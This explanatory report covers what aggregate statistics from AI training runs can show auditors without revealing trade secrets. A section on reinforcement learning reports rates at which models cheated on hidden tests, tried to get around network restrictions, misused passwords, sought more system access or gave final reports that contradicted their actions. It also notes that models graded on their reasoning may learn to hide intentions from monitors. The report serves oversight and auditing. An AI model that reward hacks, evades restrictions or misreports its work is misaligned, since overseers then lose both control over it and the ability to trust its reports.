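# Aggregate logging of AI training runs: what can be disclosed to auditors without revealing proprietary information

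## What a training run records and who wants to see it

Aggregate logging of AI training runs means summarising the detailed record of how a developer built a model in figures that outsiders can read. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model by using data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The run produces a training log, which contains measurements from each step, settings, lists of data, hardware events and saved copies of the model. Developers treat most of this as secret. Regulators, outside evaluators and the public want to know what happened in the run, and developers can sometimes answer their questions with aggregate statistics (totals, averages, rates or counts over many log entries) without handing over the log.

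### How developers train a large model

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the model goes through a very large collection of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its average error over N tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token tᵢ that came next. A lower loss L is better. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. In each training step, the program processes a batch of text, computes the gradient, which shows the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in that direction.

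*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes the resulting base model as having a lot of knowledge and little ability to use it on command. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers so that its output takes the right form. Preference tuning pushes it towards responses that a human judge, or a small model trained to predict human taste, scores higher; developers of reasoning and agent models often skip this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the outcomes, and training strengthens what led to the successful attempts. This stage can only reshape attempts that the model already makes.

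Few developers publish how long each stage takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these times for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took about 47 days, including a "midtraining" stage on selected data and a stage for long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more days. All of this ran on a cluster of 1,024 chips and would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Commercial developers may divide their time quite differently.

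Their largest runs are also much bigger. An invented pretraining run, called the example run here, trains a model with 400 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 20,000 chips for about 69 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Multiplying chips, speed and time gives about 4.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is the run's training compute. The scale is realistic. Meta's Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and ran on about 16,000 chips, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

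### From single faults to a series of models

The most detailed level of a log records individual events, such as a chip failing, a cable connection dropping, the run restarting from its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), or a monitor flagging an output. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips, where a diagnostic tool fetched tracing data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds. The unexpected interruptions in their breakdown total 678, and hardware caused 78% of them. Another 37 came from numerical errors or silent data corruption, in which a machine returns wrong numbers without reporting a fault. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

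Even a simple count of such events needs a definition. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate the example run would log about 650. At the rate of Meta's later job, 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, it would log about 400, assuming eight chips to a server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That is about 90 times the Llama 3 count on fewer chips, and most of the gap presumably comes from what each company chose to count.

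One level up, the log has a row for each training step. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), on small Romanian models, lists typical columns: training and validation loss, gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), learning rate (how far the weights move per step), processing speed and memory use, with the model's configuration recorded alongside. *Manacá-1B* (2026) reports such values over the pretraining of a Brazilian Portuguese model. The training loss fell from 11.41, equivalent to a random guess among about 90,000 tokens, to 2.48. The developers also measured the loss every 1,000 steps on text held out from training, where it ended at 2.07, equivalent to a random guess among about eight tokens. The gradient norm stayed near 0.10 for most of the run but jumped a few times, once to 24.5, and each jump coincided with a brief spike in the loss.

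Spikes like these also help to find faults. ByteDance's system looks for fivefold jumps in loss or gradient norm to catch hardware and software problems that trigger no alert. Reinforcement learning logs have different columns. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tracked mean reward, response length and the number of format violations, which is a simple count of flagged behaviour. If a step takes 20 seconds, the normal pace in Meta's large-scale tests, the example run produces about 300,000 rows.

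The next records are totals for the whole run: tokens, compute, chips, days, energy, final loss, the number of interruptions, and the data mixture (the share of each source in the training text). They also include counts of flagged behaviour, which can easily mislead without a denominator. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports that a supervising program issued no alert in a small clinical training run. It also reports that the program gave 146 verdicts, 12 of them before it had any evaluation to go on, which the absence of alerts alone would not have shown.

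The highest level covers a developer's series of runs, including small experiments and failures. Some facts appear only at this level. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a new design with Olmo 3 and finds that the new design reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a figure that neither run's log contains by itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) is also a series-level record. It plots the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward.

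### What a log can expose

A training log can expose information that belongs to three parties. The first is people whose names, messages or medical details appear in the training text. A record of which documents the model read at which step shows where their personal data is, and a checkpoint may be able to reproduce passages of it. The second is suppliers and customers with confidential data in the run, such as a licensed archive in the pretraining mixture or company documents in a fine-tuning set. Even a list of sources with their percentages may reveal a contract. The third is the developer, whose know-how includes the settings, the data mixture, the model's design, the order of the training stages and the list of what failed.

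Summarising does not protect the three equally. In *Customer data for AI use*, the lawyer Evan Brown (2026) describes a manufacturer that shares twenty years of equipment records with an AI provider, which removes names and serial numbers before using the records to improve its system. A competitor gains little from learning when one machine failed. It could gain a great deal from learning which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to precede a failure by three weeks, a pattern that appears only across many records. Brown is writing about customers' data, but the same applies to training logs. An average over millions of documents hides each person in them, but an aggregate can also be the know-how itself, as with the 35% saving in *Olmo Hybrid*.

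Small details can also reveal proprietary information. Salpekar and colleagues, describing a case of data corruption, mention that the fault hit 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, in a single "expert" of one layer. From this, a reader can learn how large the model was and that its design used separate expert components.

### What counts as a trade secret

Developers usually defend their know-how as a trade secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information, "whether tangible or intangible", that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

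The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three requirements for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

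Under the European directive, information can also be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A learning rate may be common knowledge while the full combination of settings, mixture and schedule remains protected, so a summary that lets a reader rebuild the combination does more harm than one that reveals a single element. The directive's preamble excludes trivial information and treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it would, for example, weaken the holder's ability to compete. A frontier model's loss curve probably meets that test, but the two cooling failures in Meta's breakdown probably do not.

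Both laws allow reverse engineering and independent discovery, although European law lets a contract rule out reverse engineering. A developer therefore has a weak claim to any figure that a rival can calculate from public facts, and rivals can calculate a good deal from a few totals. Publishing a figure permanently ends its secrecy, but it can stay secret if the developer shows it only to an evaluator under a duty of confidentiality. Calling a figure a trade secret does not exempt a developer from legal duties to disclose it. The European Union directive leaves those duties intact and treats disclosure in a statutory audit as lawful, while the recipients stay bound by any confidentiality obligations.

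### Four readers

The levels of the log that developers guard most closely would help a rival most. The step-level record shows which settings keep a large run stable, and the series shows which design changes improved results, so a competitor with both could skip months of experiments. Frontier developers typically treat even their internal pretraining metrics as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI conceded that its own plot gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but published it because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

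The public includes several audiences. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) distinguishes investors, who decide where to put money, civil society groups, who look for effects on people, and safety researchers. A benchmark score may help the researchers but mean little to investors. Most of these readers want to compare companies and follow trends, so a few whole-run figures in the same format every year would be more useful to them than 300,000 rows. But rivals can also read anything that is made public.

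A regulator has narrower questions, such as whether a run passed a legal threshold, which data went into it, or whether a developer's public statement was true. Totals for one named run are often enough to answer them, provided the regulator can trust the figures. But a regulator also has stronger powers and could use the same figures to open an investigation or impose a penalty, which gives the developer a motive to distort them. The figures could also become public, because rules on public access to documents can require authorities to release business information they hold.

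Outside evaluators ask for the most detail because they have to judge what the figures mean. In the autumn of 2026, the AI developer Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. This access let METR disagree with Anthropic on a point of substance. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives readers the main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted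 it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would also have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Because the safety and commercial reasons cover much the same information, an outsider can't easily tell why a given passage was removed.

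### Separate methods and no common format

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, name the problems with sharing information with all these readers. A recipient can pass the information on (the copy problem). A fact that a reader needs is often attached to facts that the owner wants to keep secret (the bundling problem). The sender can alter the record before handing it over (the edit problem). A trusted overseer eases all three problems but knows even more, and someone must then watch the overseer. Aggregation mainly addresses bundling, because the regulator gets the total without the rows. It does not show that the total is right. Readers must also take today's model documentation at face value, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain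 Problem*.

Some developers avoid the problem by publishing nearly everything. The Olmo 3 release includes its training logs, data and intermediate checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was released with checkpoints, settings and data mixtures from every major stage of a 16-billion-parameter model's training. Both runs are far smaller than the example run, and both developers chose openness as a policy.

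No standard aggregate log exists for anyone else. Allison-Hope and Wallace call for industry-wide disclosure formats, and OpenAI wants a common limit on development based on a metric that outsiders could track across companies, though it acknowledges that developers measure loss on different data. Each disclosure is currently a separate arrangement. One company publishes a loss curve, while another opens its files to an evaluator and redacts the result. The techniques for blurring a figure and for proving it correct come from separate fields of research, and developers would still have to combine them.

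## What outsiders can work out from each statistic

What a developer loses by disclosing one statistic depends on which others are already public, because readers usually combine them. A rival can find a token count in a system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model), a chip count in an interview and an electricity figure in a planning document, then multiply and divide them.

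### Compute, model size and data

To process one token, the program multiplies a number by each of the model's parameters and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N for a model with N parameters. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass, the program works out how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value, and each of these calculations costs about another 2N. Over D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

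C ≈ (2N + 2N + 2N) · D = 6 · N · D

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods behind a public database of AI models. The group counts operations directly whenever it has enough information, because estimates from hardware usually need an extra assumption.

For the example run, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It also works backwards. A rival who knows the compute and the tokens can find the size of the model:

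N = C / (6D) = (4.8 × 10²⁵) / (1.2 × 10¹⁴) = 4 × 10¹¹

A rival who knows the training compute (C) and the model's parameter count (N) can work out the number of training tokens as C / (6N), which here is 2 × 10¹³. Any two of the three figures give the third. If a developer publishes its token count and its compute figure later becomes public through a regulator's files, outsiders can work out the model's size even though the developer never stated it.

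D counts a token each time the model processes it, so if a run goes through its data twice, the dataset contains only D/2 tokens. The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which adds a few per cent for a model of this size processing several thousand tokens at a time, and more for long documents.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this estimate the most. Each token passes through only some of the model's components, so N covers only the parameters that a token actually uses. If the example run had trained such a model with two trillion parameters in total, the same compute and tokens would still give 400 billion. A rival who also knew the total would learn that one parameter in five is active, a design decision with a large effect on cost.

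Any error in the inputs also carries over to the estimate. If the rival knows the number of tokens exactly but the compute only to within a factor of three, the model could have anywhere from about 130 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters. A developer can therefore sometimes give a rough value for one of the three figures and keep the others reasonably private.

### Chips, time and energy

Outsiders can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the example run's number of chips, running time and useful speed per chip. They seldom know the useful speed, so they look up the chip's peak speed and assume a utilisation, the fraction of the peak that the run achieved. According to Epoch AI, utilisation is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. If the example run's chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly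 that of Nvidia's H100, this range gives an estimate of 3.6 to 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within a quarter of the true figure. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error. For a small medical model called MedBERT, whose developers did not report the format, Epoch AI thinks the compute could differ by a factor of four.

An auditor can use this calculation to check whether a developer's declared figures are consistent. If the developer of the example run declared only 10²⁵ operations, the declared number of chips and days would imply a utilisation of about 8%. The auditor would then want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

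Estimating from energy takes one more step, which is to convert the energy into chip-hours. Epoch AI calculates the power of a training cluster by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in a modern data centre. A 700-watt chip therefore accounts for about 1,380 watts, so the example run would draw 27.5 megawatts and use about 46 gigawatt-hours. A rival who learned only the energy use could divide it by 1,380 watts to get 33 million chip-hours. Multiplying that by the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 40% gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ again. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost $67 million.

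This estimate depends on several assumptions. The formula uses rated power, and real chips often draw less. If they averaged 80% of it, the meter would show 37 gigawatt-hours and the rival would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵. A newer chip that performs twice as many operations per joule would double the true figure. A meter for a whole site also counts the energy used by experiments and customers' queries. One advantage of energy data for an auditor is that somebody other than the developer can own the meter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using power meters to check that a data centre's declared computing adds up to its total. They list predicting a workload's best achievable utilisation and power draw as an unsolved research problem.

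Developers disclose chip-hours selectively. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) contains no figures. Elsewhere in the card, the company reports using more than 700,000 chip-hours, in units of Nvidia's A100, for an automated search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Readers can judge from this figure how extensive the search was, but rivals can learn almost nothing about the model from it. A chip-hour figure for the training run would reveal how much compute the run used.

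### How close outside estimates come

Meta has published enough about the largest Llama 3 model to test the hardware method. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. From the chip-hours alone, an outsider would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Assuming utilisation in the middle of the usual range would have given an estimate about 15% too high. Estimates of a model's size from its published design can be even closer. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, reports 213 million parameters for its model. Epoch AI gets 210 million by adding up the layers the paper describes.

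These are easy cases, because the developers had published the inputs. Frontier developers seldom release the figures needed to check an estimate, so there have been few real tests. In a separate analysis of trends, Epoch AI found that the combined growth in the number of chips, training time and chip speed did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the growth in recorded compute. This supports the method on average but is weaker evidence about any one model, and Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

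For closed models, outsiders often start from leaks. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Multiplying by the A100's peak speed and the usual utilisation gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This range is narrow partly because it assumes the leak is correct. Epoch AI puts its own GPT-4 estimate in its least certain class, where the 90% range runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate.

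Epoch AI's other classes allow for errors of a factor of three and a factor of ten. Even a factor of three would put the example run anywhere between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶. That is good enough for a rival who wants to know roughly what a competitor is building, but it may be too wide a range for a regulator who has to decide whether a run passed a threshold of 10²⁶. Estimates of one xAI run, cited by Transformer, differ tenfold.

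If a developer discloses nothing about hardware, model size or data, outsiders can still estimate training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and then reads off the compute that would produce the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. This assumes that the model's developer turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the others, so a developer with better methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Withholding the whole log therefore protects less than it seems to, although rivals' estimates will have much wider errors.

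### What losses add

A rival can do little with the final loss of a single run. With the final losses of runs at several scales, the rival can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used. A simple form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ)

E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. A and γ determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. Three runs are enough in principle to work out these three unknowns.

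Suppose a developer publishes losses of 2.20, 2.00 and 1.86 for runs of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.14, which is 0.7 times as much. By assuming that the improvement keeps shrinking by the same factor, a rival can forecast that the developer's next model, trained with 10²⁶ operations, will reach a loss of about 1.76. The same assumption puts E, the limit the loss approaches as compute grows, at about 1.53. But these estimates are sensitive to rounding. If the developer rounds the losses to 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, the calculation gives 1.85 for the next run and 1.80 for E.

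A fuller version separates model size from data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula has five unknowns, so the rival needs at least five runs that vary both model size and the number of tokens. Once fitted, it also tells the rival how to divide a budget between a larger model and more text, because the loss for a fixed budget C = 6ND is lowest when model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). Developers normally run an expensive series of small experiments to find this out. The answer depends partly on the developer's own data and design, so a rival could not copy it without checking.

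Losses also show relative efficiency. If a rival needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the loss of 1.86 that the developer reached with 10²⁵, the developer's methods are about twice as efficient. The rival learns that an improvement exists and how large it is, which may be enough to justify looking for it. The comparison works only if both companies measure loss on the same text, and OpenAI acknowledged when it published its loss series that developers do not do this.

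An auditor would use the fitted line to find runs that depart from it. A loss well below the line could mean that the method is better, that the developer used more compute than it declared, or that test text leaked into the training data.

Outsiders can learn more from a full loss curve than from the final loss alone. For example, they can estimate the vocabulary size from the first logged loss. An untrained model predicts tokens more or less at random, so its loss is close to or slightly above the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. Manacá-1B's starting loss of 11.41 suggests a vocabulary of at most about 90,000 tokens.

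Later features of the loss curve show what the engineers did. After a crash, the program reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then, so an unedited log contains some step numbers twice, and a curve plotted against the date has a gap. The loss often falls more steeply when the developer lowers the learning rate, so a bend late in the run shows roughly when that began. If the loss jumps to a new level and stays there, without a spike in the gradient norm, it often means that the training text changed. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so adding more of it lowers the loss without a matching gain in ability.

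Outsiders can detect changes in batch size from the noise in the loss curve. Each step's loss is an average over one batch, and its random variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a curve that suddenly becomes half as noisy suggests a batch four times as large. A simpler way to estimate the average batch size is to divide total tokens by total steps. In the example run, 20 trillion tokens over 300,000 steps is about 67 million tokens per batch.

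All this can help an auditor find undeclared restarts or a late change of data, but it also gives a rival something close to a copy of the training schedule. Manacá-1B's developers measured the held-out loss every 1,000 steps. Publishing only those values would reduce 300,000 points to 300 and hide the batch noise and most short spikes, though the learning-rate schedule and the large changes of data would probably still be visible.

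### Data mixtures, faults and the division of compute

An auditor needs the data mixture to check where the text came from and whether the developer had a right to use it. Each source's percentage reveals more once the total token count is public. A source with a 3% share of 20 trillion tokens supplied 600 billion, including repeats, and few archives are that large, so a competitor might identify the supplier from the size alone. Reporting only broad categories, such as web text, code and books, avoids most of this risk but hides the sources that a copyright holder would ask about.

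An auditor can use a count of interruptions to judge how reliable the cluster was and whether machines were corrupting results. A rival can also use it to estimate the size of the cluster, but only if they know what the developer counted as an interruption, since companies' definitions differ widely. For example, 650 interruptions in 69 days imply about 20,000 chips at Llama 3's failure rate, or about 33,000 at the rate in Meta's later job. Publishing a rate per thousand chips per day, with a definition, would let auditors judge reliability without giving rivals this clue to the cluster's size.

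How a company divides its chips among training, experiments and customers reflects its strategy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments collect these figures confidentially, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. It also suggests that third parties estimate them from public sources. Some already do, and Transformer cites one estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to serve its models.

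### Counts of cheating during reinforcement learning

Different rules apply to safety counts because outsiders can't use them to calculate a model's size. The most common are counts of reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as an unintended solution that earns a high reward. In a coding task, for example, a model might find the hidden tests and write a program that passes them without solving the problem. An auditor wants to know how often this succeeded, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives another reason, which is that in Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

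Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives unusually detailed figures. Anthropic sampled task attempts, called episodes, at every step of reinforcement learning and had an older model judge them. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20–28% for all the models compared. The two rates cover different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other does not show how often attempts to cheat succeeded. In 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of tasks, the model's final report contradicted what it had done.

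For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic's tool also flagged attempts to gain more access to the surrounding computer system in about 0.2% of episodes. The sample size lets a reader judge how precise these rates are. In a sample of 300,000, for example, 0.01% would be only 30 episodes, and chance could move the figure by about a third in either direction.

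Reporting a share with a sample size also lets the developer keep the size of the training run private. If Anthropic had published the total number of cheating episodes together with their share, a rival could have worked out how many episodes the whole run contained, and from that how much the company spends on reinforcement learning.

A rival can tell from the categories in the card that Anthropic trains on long coding tasks with hidden tests, mathematics, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and separate tasks meant to teach honest and harmless behaviour. The figures for misuse of passwords and access keys are the most informative. The classifier flagged none of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a fixed set of older tasks, but 0.43% of its episodes on the full set, which includes newer tasks. A rival could guess from the difference that many of the new tasks involve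 logins.

Anthropic explains this statistic, so outsiders don't have to guess. Some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and training rewarded it for guessing common ones. The company then audited all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. This discloses how Anthropic builds and tests its tasks, but it is mainly useful to a rival as a warning. The card doesn't include the tasks themselves, which are expensive to make and are what a competitor would most like to have.

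The counts include only what the monitoring catches, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic built its classifiers for false reports and misuse of passwords to flag only clear cases, so they probably undercount. At OpenAI, according to Rogero, models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash in July 2026 alerted the company. Any count for those months would have left out this exploitation. Changes in the tasks also affect the rates. Anthropic warns that each of its models trained on a different mixture of tasks, so a falling rate may reflect better tasks rather than a better model.

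A curve over the run would be more useful to an auditor than a single rate. Rogero reproduces one from Alibaba's Qwen team, which plotted a coding benchmark score against training steps with and without a program that blocks cheating. Comparing the two shows how much of the apparent progress came from cheating. But it also shows competitors how quickly Qwen's models improve and over how many steps, which a single rate would not.

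Some counts concern the developer's own mistakes. Developers generally keep a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) from the grader (the program that scores its attempts), because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the grader and also affected two earlier models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* names the released models affected by a similar mistake, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reports no clear harm to the company's ability to monitor them. Of all the figures in the log, these probably offer auditors the most benefit relative to the risk of disclosure,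 since a rival can do almost nothing with the 8%.

No rule requires a developer to keep reporting a category. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A developer that chooses its own categories can drop one when the number gets worse, and readers may not notice.

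### Developers that publish the whole log

Open developers differ in what they release, and each kind of material allows a different check. Anyone can use Olmo 3's logs to follow the course of the run, its data to search for a particular document, and its intermediate checkpoints to repeat a stretch of the training and see whether they get the same result. In 2022, Meta published the engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and when the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Chan and colleagues cite the Marin project's published record to show that monitoring a large run involves rules of thumb and improvised fixes.

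A published log lets outsiders compare training runs, as Olmo Hybrid's developers did when they used the full record of Olmo 3 to measure their 35% saving in tokens. It is harder to judge from these cases what a developer loses by publishing. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, and AMD, the company behind Instella-MoE, earns its money from chips, so neither depends on keeping a training method secret. Olmo 3's pretraining also took about 48,000 chip-days, compared with 1.4 million for the example run, so outsiders can learn little from its log about what goes wrong at the largest scale. These projects show that publishing a log is practical and that a developer can keep operating afterward, but not what a company that sells access to its models would lose.

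Apart from its effect on competition, openness also limits the data a developer can use. A developer that intends to publish its training data cannot easily include a confidential archive or a customer's documents, which rules out some of the best material.

Once anyone can read a working learning-rate schedule for a 32-billion-parameter model in an open log, a closed developer's ordinary schedule is less valuable as a secret. The developer still has reason to protect whatever it does better or differently, but closed developers tend to withhold the ordinary parts too. For example, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

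### The statistics compared

The last column gives the least revealing form of each statistic that would still let an auditor answer their main question. "Auditor only" means disclosure to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality.

| Statistic | Use to an auditor | What it exposes to a rival | Safest useful form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of the run; whether it passed a threshold | Model size or tokens, if the other is public | Rough range in public; exact figure for the auditor |
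| Parameters | Check on declared compute | Tokens, if compute is public; share of active parameters | Auditor only |
| Tokens | Scale of data use | Model size, if compute is public; batch size, if steps are public | Rounded total |
| Chips and days | Second route to compute | Compute to within about a quarter, if the chip type is known; cost | Auditor only |
| Energy | Check from a meter the developer need not own | Approximate chip-hours | Total for a site over a long period |
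| Final losses at several scales | Runs that depart from the trend | Scaling law; relative efficiency | Rounded values, or the fitted line for the auditor only |
| Loss at every step | Restarts, faults, undeclared changes | Training schedule, data changes, batch size | Auditor only; a few widely spaced points in public |
| Data mixture | Origin and lawfulness of the text | Recipe; identity of suppliers | Broad categories in public; named sources for the auditor |
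| Interruptions | Reliability; corrupted results | Size of the cluster | Rate per thousand chips per day, with a definition |
| Division of compute | Balance of training, research and service | Company strategy | Total for the whole industry |
| Rewarded cheating | Whether training reinforced bad behaviour | Types of training task | Share of episodes by broad category, with sample size |
| Accidental grading of reasoning | Quality of the developer's controls | Very little | Share of episodes and names of affected models, in public |

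## Pretraining loss as a published figure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward, a figure that frontier developers usually keep private. Within two weeks, Microsoft had tested one of its own models on the same text, METR had calculated a rate of progress from OpenAI's plot, and Anthropic had published its own curve in response. The episode shows that outsiders can learn from one number per model, but that they go wrong if they treat it as a measure of everything.

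### What OpenAI released

For each model, OpenAI reported the log-perplexity on one test set, a fixed snapshot of its own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. With a loss of 0.99, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens at each position. For a model with a loss of 0.76, the number is about 2.1. The range is narrow because code is repetitive, and any competent model predicts much of it easily.

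Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the choice of test set in a footnote. OpenAI currently relies on this loss figure more than any other to judge its pretraining. Loss on code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

The post doesn't include model sizes, token counts, compute figures, data mixtures or the test code, so a rival can't fit a scaling law to the losses directly. It would have to pair them with outside estimates of compute, which for closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of three. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, as they would if both started from the same base model. A competitor could conclude that o1's advantage came from later training.

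### The case for publishing, and the proposed limits

Pachocki's argument depends on the premise that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, draw them out. If this is right, a fall in pretraining loss gives early warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. Developers can also keep measuring loss from one generation to the next, whereas benchmarks become less useful as models master them. By GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

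OpenAI was surprised when a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve important open mathematical problems, which its researchers had been giving to their models for more than a year. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. In his view, this urgency outweighed the help that the plot would give competitors.

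He proposed that developers agree on common limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

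According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

Choosing the number would also be hard, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of the code is inherently unpredictable, so this floor is above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a better model could still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a limit that looks cautious in units of loss might still allow a large leap in ability.

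### What outsiders read from the curve

The most widely quoted conclusion is that pretraining loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, by about 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022. It comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits a straight line on each side of a breakpoint. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model.

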